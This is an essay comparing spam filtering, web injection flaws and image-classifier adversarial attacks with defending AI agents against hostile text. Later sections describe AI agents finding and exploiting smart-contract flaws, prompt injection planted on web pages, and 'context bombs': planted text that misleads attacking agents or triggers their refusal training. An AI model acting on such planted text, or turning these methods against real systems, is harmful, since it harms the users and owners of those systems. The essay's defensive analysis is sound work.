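Rao and Reiley put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, compared with about $200 million in revenue for spammers and the merchants they advertise. The costs include wasted time, missed messages, extra servers and the filters themselves. The comparison is rough, since a passage from their paper quoted in the New Statesman gives about $20 billion as the worldwide cost, and Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) gives the spammers' benefit as about $300 million. On any of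 these figures, spam cost other people at least 60 times what it earned.

### Defences that spammers could write their way around

The first filters looked for suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them. Later filters recognised whole messages, so spammers wrote software that made each message slightly different. When providers asked users to report spam, spammers opened accounts and voted that their own messages were not spam. For these countermoves, spammers mainly needed more text or more clicks, which software can produce cheaply.

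*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes how routine this had become. In 2010 the researchers obtained 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet whose operators rented it to other spammers and provided an instruction manual and a support team. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, so customers could test a draft and revise it until it passed. This is the private practice that weakens the defender in Lohn's model, because mail companies could not see the failed drafts.

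A draft that gets past SpamAssassin may still fail at Gmail, which doesn't give spammers a copy of its filter. Gmail accepted a significant share of Storm's messages and later moved them to the junk folder. Storm's computers would have reported these as successful deliveries, so the operators learned little from these failures. By contrast, 3.5% of the failed deliveries in Cutwail's records came with a notice that the content looked like spam, which helps someone rewriting a message.

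Blacklists were harder to evade because they target the computer that sends a message, so any message from a listed computer may be blocked, whatever its wording. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, which gave them a constant supply of new computers but required them to keep infecting more. Kanich and colleagues found 81% of the Storm botnet's sending computers on one large blacklist. Of the computers that were not listed at first but were added later, half were added within an hour and a half. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that about 13% of the Cutwail botnet's computers were on at least one blacklist after an hour, 75% after six hours and 90% after about 18.

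CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, made it more expensive to open an email account. Spammers then paid people to solve them. If a solution costs a tenth of a cent and an account can send 10,000 messages before the provider closes it, the CAPTCHA adds only 10 cents per million messages. If the provider closes the account after 100 messages, the CAPTCHA adds $10 per million, which is more than the lower of Rao and Reiley's two prices for sending. CAPTCHAs therefore work much better when the provider also detects spam quickly.

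Despite all this, Cutwail's records showed that mail servers had accepted about 517 billion of 1.7 trillion attempted messages since June 2009, or 30%. That is slightly higher than Storm's rate two years earlier. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the long contest between spammers and defenders had changed how spammers operate without significantly changing the spam problem.

The contest may also have changed who could afford to spam. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the big business of spam botnets*, sending spam through Cutwail cost $100 to $500 per million messages. Even at the lowest price, Storm's pharmacy campaign, which made 28 sales, would have needed more than 700 to cover the cost from commissions. The rented servers were used most often for phishing, with 16 campaigns, followed by malware with six, and only two campaigns advertised pharmaceuticals. We would expect this pattern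 if higher costs mainly drive out attackers who earn little from each success, since a stolen bank password can be worth much more than a commission on pills. But the data come from one botnet, and other explanations are possible.

### Payment banks

Sellers of spam-advertised goods need banks to collect their customers' payments, and few banks were willing to help. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) describes how researchers bought the advertised products and traced the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam in the study. Virus Bulletin warned that closing the accounts used for these payments would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

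In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when companies tried to cut off card payments to sellers who were using their brands. The researchers followed 40 sales networks for two years, buying counterfeit software and pharmaceuticals and recording which bank took the money. Over the same period, the companies began making their own test purchases and taking the evidence to the card networks, which could fine a seller's bank if it continued to handle the payments.

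A seller can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank can take weeks, and the old bank may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars held back to cover refunds and fines. The company making the complaint pays a few tens of dollars for a test purchase, so this defence, unusually, costs far less than the attacker's response.

Nearly all the accounts that companies complained about disappeared within 30 days. When a software seller's account disappeared after a complaint, McCoy and colleagues could make no further purchases from the seller in 38% of cases, compared with 18% when there had been no complaint. For pharmacies, the figures were 13% and 18%. Pharmacies usually moved to another bank, which was expensive but did not put them out of business. Only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts drew complaints, so these percentages are imprecise. However,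 messages between spammers also pointed to a collapse in the software trade. One spammer wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software maker had pursued every seller and every new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept those sellers. Complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies had more money to spend on surviving them.

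The sellers adapted, but most of their countermeasures lost them sales or risked fines. Some pharmacies demanded identification from new customers to keep out investigators. One spammer complained that new customers then stopped buying, and another that only about 10% of orders went through. Pharmacies also disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, at the risk of large fines. By the end of the study, about 70% of recent pharmacy payments carried the wrong category, compared with roughly 10% in 2010. Two software sellers kept their banks with a less costly change: they stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint.

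This approach also depends on the victim being a willing customer who pays by card, so it does little against someone who spreads malware or steals passwords. A bank account is a good place to attack a spam business, but researchers had to look beyond the messages to find it. Stefan Savage, who worked on both the Storm and the payment studies, said in USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage* that security researchers had not understood how attackers made money, and so had not realised that their technical measures played "minor roles, at best".

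### Takedowns and sender authentication

Defenders have also tried to shut down botnets. The Cutwail botnet survived the closure of two of its hosting companies in 2008 and 2009. In 2010, the security company FireEye attacked it, which reduced spam for several weeks. Later that year, Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 30 of its control servers and persuaded hosting companies to close more than 20 of them. Spam from Cutwail fell sharply in the short term, but it may not have stayed down, since the botnet had recovered before and servers are much easier to replace than banks.

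A slower but more lasting change is sender authentication, which lets a mail provider check that a message really comes from the domain it claims to come from. Without it, a spammer can exploit the reputation of a bank or shop by pretending to send from its domain. Authentication also lets the provider judge each domain on its record. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that from February 2024 anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users would have to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscription and keep the share of their mail that users reported as spam below a limit. Yahoo backed the same changes. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and now temporarily or permanently rejects messages that break the rules.

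Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, from a company that works on email authentication, reports Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them. That is a large change in how people send email, but it doesn't show that spam fell by 65%, because some of those messages came from honest companies with badly configured systems, and a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it. Authentication does force bulk spammers to use a domain whose reputation worsens as people complain.

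### Spam and phishing by language models

Language models let spammers write a fluent, original message for each recipient for little money. This may matter less for ordinary advertising spam than it seems, because Storm and Cutwail already varied every message automatically, and spammers still need computers to send the messages, domains that spam filters trust and a bank that will process customers' payments. A model helps a spammer most against filters that classify messages by their wording.

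In phishing, however, personal messages succeeded 4.5 times as often as generic ones in the experiment that Herley cites. Suppose that sending costs $33 per million messages and a language model can personalise each one for a hundredth of a cent, or $100 per million. Personalising then makes the total cost about four times as high, so it pays if it raises the success rate 4.5 times. If the model costs a tenth of a cent per message, the total is about 31 times as high and generic messages are the better choice. Falling model prices can therefore quickly make personal phishing the standard method.

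Google's published figures do not show whether this has happened, because they do not separate text written by language models from the rest. In 2023, Kumaran wrote that Gmail was stopping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. The authentication figures for 2024 count messages by whether the sender can prove their domain. If the 15 billion blocked messages are 99.9% of the unwanted total, about 15 million still get through each day. Even a steady overall rate could hide a serious change in which messages get through, because a small number of convincing phishing messages would barely affect a total that includes billions of crude adverts.

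Language models have therefore probably given attackers more of an advantage in phishing than in advertising. Defences that don't depend on a message's wording, such as blacklists and sender authentication, are the most likely to keep working. But a phisher who has taken over someone's email account gets past much of that protection too, because the message comes from a genuine address with a good record.

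### How far AI agents share these conditions

Spam defences work tolerably well partly because defenders see so much spam. A single campaign reaches millions of people, many of whom notice it and can report it with one click. Blacklist operators also run decoy addresses that honest senders have no reason to write to. Developers of AI agents could set up decoys too, but people using the agents are much less likely to notice an attack. A person who asks an agent to summarise a web page may never see the text that misled it, and an attack aimed at one company may appear in only a few logs.

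The most effective fixes against spam generalise because they target something the spammer has to reuse. Blocking a computer or closing a bank account stops every message that depends on it, whatever the wording. An email assistant can benefit directly from the blacklists and authentication already used against spam. These defences are less useful to an agent that browses the web, because an attacker can post a prompt injection as a comment on a website with an excellent record. Payment controls work best against attackers who need a customer to buy something, such as companies that plant text to make AI systems recommend their products.

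Defenders have made real but expensive progress against spam, mainly by raising spammers' costs other than writing the text, which is free. Defenders of AI agents can do the same where attackers need accounts, domains or a way to receive money, but they can do little where an attacker only needs to post a sentence and wait for an agent to read it.

Spam defenders also have more time than defenders of AI agents. Only about 10% of the people who visited Storm's pharmacy came immediately after the spam went out, and another 10% came between a week and a month later. A provider that recognises a campaign after an hour can still protect many of the people who have already received it. An AI agent may read a message and act on it within seconds, so a fix an hour later protects only the agents that have not yet read it.

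People are also hard to persuade. Only about one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything, and only a tiny minority of recipients had clicked through to it. An agent that mistakes an attacker's text for an instruction is not protected by this reluctance.

Spam filtering differs most from defending an AI agent in how much harm one failure does. If someone receives 10,000 spam messages a year and the filter stops 99.9% of them, ten get through, and deleting them takes less than a minute. If an agent received 10,000 malicious messages a year behind an equally good filter and obeyed the ten that got through, at an average loss of $100 each, its user would lose $1,000 a year, which is more than the $600 a year that the hypothetical email assistant was worth.

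## Web applications: fixing flaws one by one and removing whole classes

Web developers faced hostile text long before AI developers did. Anyone can type into a search box or a comment form, and many early websites carried out commands visitors typed there. Developers dealt with this partly by patching flaws one at a time and partly by changing how programs handle text so that this kind of flaw could no longer occur.

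### Text that a program takes for a command

Programs ask databases for information in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname, and builds each request by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This works until a customer called O'Brien comes along:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

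The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, reads the remaining letters as part of the command, and returns an error. O'Brien has accidentally written outside the space meant for data. In SQL injection, an attacker does this on purpose and writes a valid command after the apostrophe. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, defines it as the database interpreting input "as SQL instead of ordinary user data".

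Cross-site scripting, or XSS, does something similar to other people's browsers. If a website displays comments exactly as visitors typed them, someone who signs as `<b>Ann</b>` will appear as Ann in bold type, because browsers read those tags as formatting. Bold type is harmless, but the site would also pass on a script (a small program) typed into a comment. Every visitor's browser would run the script when it opened the page, often with access to whatever that visitor could see or do on the site.

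### A filter and a parameterised query

Programmers can fix SQL injection flaws one at a time by rejecting any input that contains an apostrophe or a suspicious word. But this filter also rejects legitimate names such as O'Brien, and attackers can look for wordings that its author didn't think of, as spammers did. Programmers also have to remember to apply the filter everywhere it is needed. If a website builds 500 different queries from visitors' text and its programmers get 99% of them right, attackers can still exploit the other five.

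A parameterised query avoids the problem. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database interprets this command before it looks at anything the visitor typed. It then receives the surname separately, as a value to compare with the surnames it has stored. A search for O'Brien returns the right record. If an attacker types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds none.

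This fix removes the whole class of flaws because it works whatever the input contains. Nobody needs to have seen the attack before or to judge whether the input looks malicious, so rewording the attack does not help the attacker. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so its developer cannot simply copy the method.

Even in databases, the method protects only the queries that use it. The gap can hold a value but not the name of a table, so programmers sometimes go back to pasting text together. Web pages are harder to protect because a page mixes text, links and scripts, and each needs different treatment. Modern tools for building pages handle most of this automatically, for example by converting the `<` in Ann's signature into a code that makes the browser display the symbol.

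### The quarrel over "penetrate and patch"

Security engineers have long used the scornful name "penetrate and patch" for releasing software and then fixing whatever attackers break. Gary McGraw, one of the practice's best-known critics, argued that developers can patch only the flaws they know about, that hurried patches often treat a symptom or introduce new flaws, and that many users never install them. Marcus Ranum, who built some of the first commercial firewalls, included the practice in a 2005 list of the dumbest ideas in computer security, arguing that if it worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security flaws by then.

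Both wanted developers to design security in from the start. The usual reply is that deployed systems reveal flaws that no design review would find, because many flaws come from coding mistakes, parts that interact badly, or uses nobody imagined. Developers may also need to see many examples of a flaw to work out what they have in common. After hundreds of injection attacks, for example, they can suspect the practice of pasting text into commands rather than one programmer's carelessness. On this view, patching is a reasonable way to learn which design to change, and the critics are right about developers who patch and never change the design.

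Ranum's remark about Internet Explorer can be tested, at least for other software. If patching works, flaws should become harder to find. Critics had complained for years that software did not seem to improve, but *The security of OpenBSD* points out that they lacked the numbers to show it.

### Whether flaws run out

Rescorla's data could not rule out an endless supply of flaws, and did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They collected every flaw that five public sources had recorded over seven and a half years, and searched old versions by hand to find when each one had entered the code.

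The researchers found 140 flaws, 62% of which were already in the version they started from, released in May 1998. People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. According to a statistical model, the expected rate of these reports fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42 days. By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 40.

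So the supply of flaws did shrink, but slowly, even with developers who cared a lot about security. Of the original flaws that were found, half took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment and Schechter also warn that flaw reports do not record how many people were looking or how skilled they were, so a falling rate could partly reflect a loss of interest among searchers. But their count may also understate the improvement, because it ignores changes that made the remaining flaws less dangerous, such as randomising where programs store things in memory.

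New code kept adding flaws. The version released six months after the first had almost four times as many known flaws per line of new code, perhaps because it added security features that attracted researchers' attention. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both products became more secure, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Ranum was therefore too pessimistic about patching old code, but patching does much less for a product that changes quickly, as AI products do.

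### How often two people find the same flaw

A defender who finds a flaw helps users most if an attacker has found it too, or soon will. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a rare private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. All of them used flaws that had no public fix when the exploits' owners found them. On average, the exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

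After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. Someone who held 100 secret flaws could therefore expect others to find and disclose about six of them in a year. The news site CyberScoop reports that the study's figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Even the 14-year figure is only half the 80% threshold for publishing in the earlier example based on Rescorla's condition.

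*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found higher rediscovery rates of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. The two studies may differ because they looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's were good enough for a professional to turn into a working exploit and keep, while popular products attract many people who report whatever they find first. RAND's rate also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, so the true overlap between attackers could be larger.

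Most of the flaws that defenders fix are not ones that a particular attacker was about to use. Roughly the same thing happens in Anderson's example, where Brian, the defender, fixes thousands of bugs but probably misses the one that Paddy, the attacker, has found.

### Paying strangers to look

Many companies reduce this disadvantage by paying outsiders for the flaws they report. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of these "bug bounties" for two browsers:

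| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost about $190,000 a year and uncovered about a quarter of the flaws that its browser's developers fixed. Finifter and colleagues concluded that this compared well with hiring full-time researchers. Most recipients had earned only one reward, so the companies had many people looking at their products briefly, each in a different way. That is useful if, as Brady and colleagues found, new testers notice flaws that earlier testers missed.

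A bug bounty is cheap for the company because it pays only for success. The people looking for flaws are not paid for failed searches, and they used to have to do the work of writing a convincing report as well. Language models removed the work of writing. If a report costs a cent to generate and a successful one earns $500, sending 40,000 reports is profitable even if only one is right, but the company still has to read them all.

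### What happened to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports, and only a small fraction turned out to be real security flaws.

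The project then began receiving reports that people had generated with AI and evidently not checked. One example in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) concerned a nonexistent function and included an invented crash and debugging session. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg added a form to ask submitters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg also tried banning offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty.

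Better models then solved the quality problem but increased the workload. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by October, AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy, so the project could not in good conscience ignore them. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) records about ten new reports a day at one point that month, about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Assessing each one takes hours or days, because AI tools are good at finding bugs but weaker at judging which ones matter for security. If the average were four hours, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time on assessment alone. Fixes are usually quick once maintainers have confirmed a flaw.

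Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described the maintainers as overloaded and announced that they would handle flaws of low or medium severity in public from October 26. Anyone can then help, but attackers can also read about a flaw before users have the fix. More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, so the project accepted this risk for most of them. Rescorla worried about the same risk for software that users have to update themselves.

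The case also shows that a search that finds nothing can be misleading. On August 24, Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed nothing either. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that a third company, AISLE, ran its own system and had submitted 29 reports by the next day. Six of them led to entries in the public catalogue of security flaws (CVEs). Fort was writing for AISLE, which sells the system, but the comparison of zero and 29 came from Stenberg. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an automated email that Stenberg received in November from an Anthropic scanning service, which listed 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low.

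AI has therefore made it more common for people to find the same flaw when they run the same tool, and maintainers now receive duplicate reports as a result. Stenberg thought that if the project had not asked for the November scan, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems. That makes each fix more valuable than RAND's figures suggest, since an attacker may well be running the same tool. But attackers can also use a less popular tool, which can still find flaws that the popular ones miss.

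### Cheap exploitation

In 2017, an attacker who had found a flaw still had to turn it into a working exploit, which Ablon and Bogart found took a median of 22 days. AI systems can now both find flaws and write exploits, and in some cases the proceeds of an attack already cover its cost.

The AI company Anthropic tested this in October 2025 on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They are unusually well suited to theft because a successful exploit produces money directly, without a bank or a helper. Two AI agents, one running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5, examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. Running the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476.

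That is about $1.22 per contract. With an average gain of $1,847 per success, the agent needed about one success in 1,510 contracts to break even. It managed one in about 1,420, for a profit of only $218. If the model had cost half as much to use, the profit would have been about nine times as large. The test is also more than a year old. Contracts are usually much smaller than browsers or operating systems, so the cost per contract is a poor guide to the cost for those.

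By November 2026, a growing number of reports indicated that attackers needed drastically less time than before (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). Users who took three weeks to install an update once had a fair chance of doing so before anyone had written an exploit for the flaw it fixed, but they can no longer count on that.

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic's scanning service is an attempt at this. But they cannot speed up every part of their work as easily. *Beyond Success Rate* found that AI agents investigating an intrusion do not improve with extra spending the way attacking agents do. Their success depends more on using tools in a disciplined way and finding the right records. Human judgement was also the slow step at curl.

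### Text planted for the attacker's AI

An attacker who uses an AI agent is exposed to the agent's weaknesses, including its tendency to act on text it reads. Defenders can exploit this by planting text for the agent to find. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap* proposed ways to misdirect attacking agents or trap them in loops. In October 2026, Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, published a larger test of the idea. Townsend (2026), in *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the planted material cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold.

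Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* compares ordinary decoys, which only raise an alarm, with nine kinds of deception, used separately and together. Agents running on seven models each had up to two hours to attack a simulated company's cloud account, starting with limited permissions. One deception was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys, which led some agents to leave vulnerable systems alone. Others gave agents pointless work, such as decoding files or reading an endless supply of pages. With all nine in place, OpenAI's Astra model took almost nine times as long and achieved less than half as much.

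This defence raised the cost of attack without fixing any vulnerabilities. How much that helps depends on the attacker's margin. If breaking into a company costs $10 in model fees and the attacker expects a $100,000 ransom, raising the cost to $230 would barely reduce the profit. An attacker with margins like those in the smart-contract test would lose money. The delay may help defenders more than the added cost, because it gives them a chance to respond to the alarm. Without deception, an agent needs only 15 to 20 minutes to take over Tracebit's most complex test environment completely, according to the company.

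Attackers can also adapt to deceptive text, as they can to any other text. An earlier version of the technique planted a string that triggered an attacking model's safety training and made it refuse to continue. In Tracebit's *Context bombs*, this cut complete takeovers from 36% of runs to 1%. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that the string cannot work on a model without such safeguards, and attackers can run such models themselves. The October techniques mostly avoid this weakness, but attackers can study them and instruct their agents accordingly. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the results, and the 23-fold figure was measured before attackers had months to adapt.

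### Where the injection flaws went

Developers have had parameterised queries and similar tools to prevent SQL injection and XSS for many years, but two well-known rankings seem to conflict on how well these tools have worked.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Heise's *Awareness for Web Security* reports that injection came fifth in the 2025 edition, outside the top three for the first time. It would probably have fallen earlier if OWASP had not added cross-site scripting (XSS) to the category in 2021. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) explains that developers now rarely build applications from scratch. The frameworks they use handle databases and web pages safely by default, so a programmer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce either flaw.

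Yet in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), XSS ranks first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 publicly catalogued flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). These flaws probably remain common because a safe method protects only the programs that use it, and the catalogue covers software of every age and quality, including code by people who still insert text directly into commands. MITRE lists only seven XSS flaws and four SQL injection flaws with known exploitation, so most flaws of these two kinds may have done little damage.

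Google dealt with the problem of adoption by making safe interfaces compulsory. Its programmers have to build queries and pages with tools that accept outside text only as data, and automatic checks reject code that bypasses them. Christoph Kern, one of the engineers responsible, reported that XSS flaws then became rare in products where they had been common. This didn't require better filters or training programmers to be more careful.

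Most of the progress against injection in modern web applications therefore seems to have come from fixes that remove the whole class of flaw. No controlled experiment shows this, but patching can't easily explain NVISO's observation or Google's experience, since patching one website doesn't protect the next one somebody builds. Patching did help to show which class needed removing, and it remains the only remedy for old code that nobody will rewrite.

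Fixing flaws one by one deserves more of the credit for the security of operating systems and browsers, whose flaws are too varied for one change to remove. OpenBSD's developers used this approach to roughly halve the rate of new flaw reports in seven and a half years. Design also made a large difference to how much damage flaws could do. Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome and attributed this to a difference in architecture. Chrome ran much of its riskiest code in a sandbox, a restricted area that a successful attacker still had to escape.

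Fixing flaws one by one is also the main remedy for missing authorisation, where a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something. This flaw rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's ranking. A database cannot determine from a well-formed query whether a customer should be allowed to see a particular invoice, so developers have to write the rule for each application and correct it when they get it wrong.

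## Experiments on image classifiers: defences proposed and broken

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". Like a language model, it learns its task from examples, and nobody has found a design change that protects it the way parameterised queries protect a database. Researchers have proposed defences for classifiers for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of them. Much of this work predates 2025 and used systems far simpler than today's language models, but the contest between defences and adaptive attacks is unusually well documented.

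### Adversarial examples

In 2013, two research groups showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example*.

The usual test defines "slightly" by limiting how much each pixel may change. A pixel has three colour values, each from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most a fixed amount, often 8. CIFAR-10, a common set of test pictures, contains 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so with a limit of 8 an attacker has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of it to choose from.

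Nobody can try every allowed change to a picture, so attackers search for changes that fool the classifier. If they have a copy of the network, they can calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error. Together these directions make up the *gradient*. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The test result is the *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The true figure may be lower, because a better search might find adversarial examples that this one missed.

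### Three studies of broken defences

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten such detectors. Most of their designers had not tested them against an attacker who knew about the detector.

One defence added a category for adversarial examples to the classifier. It caught 98.5% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits, but those attacks had been aimed at the unprotected classifier. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same method at the protected one, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Keeping the protected classifier's details secret barely helped. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on different pictures and attacked that, and 98% of the altered pictures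 also fooled the protected classifier.

Another detector worked because the standard attacks happened to change the borders of the digit images, which are almost always blank. An attacker who knew this could leave the borders alone. The detector relied on an incidental feature of existing attacks, much as an early spam filter relied on particular words.

A year later, designers were using stronger attacks in their tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that a leading conference had accepted. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, which stopped the usual search without removing the adversarial examples. One of these resized each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had tried attacks on a few fixed sizes and positions, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally "impossible".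 Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

By 2020, nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table gives examples from the last two studies. The permitted change to each pixel varies, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

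| Defence | Robust accuracy its designers reported | After the new attack | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged the gradient over random choices |
| Coarser encoding of colours, with adversarial training (2018) | 80% | 30% | Replaced abrupt steps with a smooth approximation |
| Network with deliberately erratic gradients (2020) | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 random nearby points |
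| Several networks trained to disagree (2020) | 48.4% | 0% | Searched for longer, then used a second method |
| Several networks with error-correcting codes (2020) | 57% | under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable calculation |
| Separate detector for each category (2020) | 55% | 37% | Aimed at each wrong category in turn |

Some of the original tests had stopped too early. The original evaluation of the networks trained to disagree used attacks of only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to zero after repeated attempts with a second attack method.

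Another of the thirteen defences relied on so much randomness that it mislabelled even an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one mislabelling.

Across the three studies, attackers evaded or weakened 30 of 32 defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported on every one. They found that no single strategy would have beaten them all, and concluded that an expert had to adapt the attack to each defence. That took considerable effort in 2020, but it may take people much less now that AI agents can find flaws and write exploits, as they did in Anthropic's smart-contract test.

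*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences, and that the same adversarial examples often fooled several detectors. Lohn's case for adding layers does not apply to these combinations, because it requires the layers to fail independently.

### Training against the worst attack

Athalye and colleagues could not weaken two of the nine defences from 2018, both of them forms of adversarial training. The stronger came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, *θ*, to make its average error on the training pictures as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the error on the worst permitted version of each picture:

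minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change to the picture and *L* is the network's error. The maximum is over every *δ* that changes no colour value by more than the limit. Each training step searches for the *δ* that most increases the current network's error, then trains the network on the changed picture.

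A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples can learn to recognise that set and little else. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with a one-step attack, which produces a narrow range of examples. When the permitted changes were large, the network learned those examples but had no resistance to attacks of several steps. When they trained with a multi-step attack instead, they generated new attacks against each improved version of the network. They also ran searches from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and nearly all the searches ended at a similar level of error. Other gradient-based attacks were therefore unlikely to find examples much worse than those the network had trained on.

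On CIFAR-10, this protection made training take roughly eight times as much computing, because each training step needed a seven-step search and each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the network made more than twice as many mistakes on them. Under the strongest attack the researchers tried, it labelled only 45.8% of pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues add that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

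RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress since then, using a standard set of four attacks together with adaptive ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% right without an attack, so the protected model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on harmless pictures. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. The protected CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on harmless pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

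Progress on larger photographs has also been slow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes tests of several models on the same 1,000 photographs, with the attacker's changes to each one limited to half the usual size. A model from 2020 labelled 40.0% correctly under attack, and one from 2024 labelled 53.1%.

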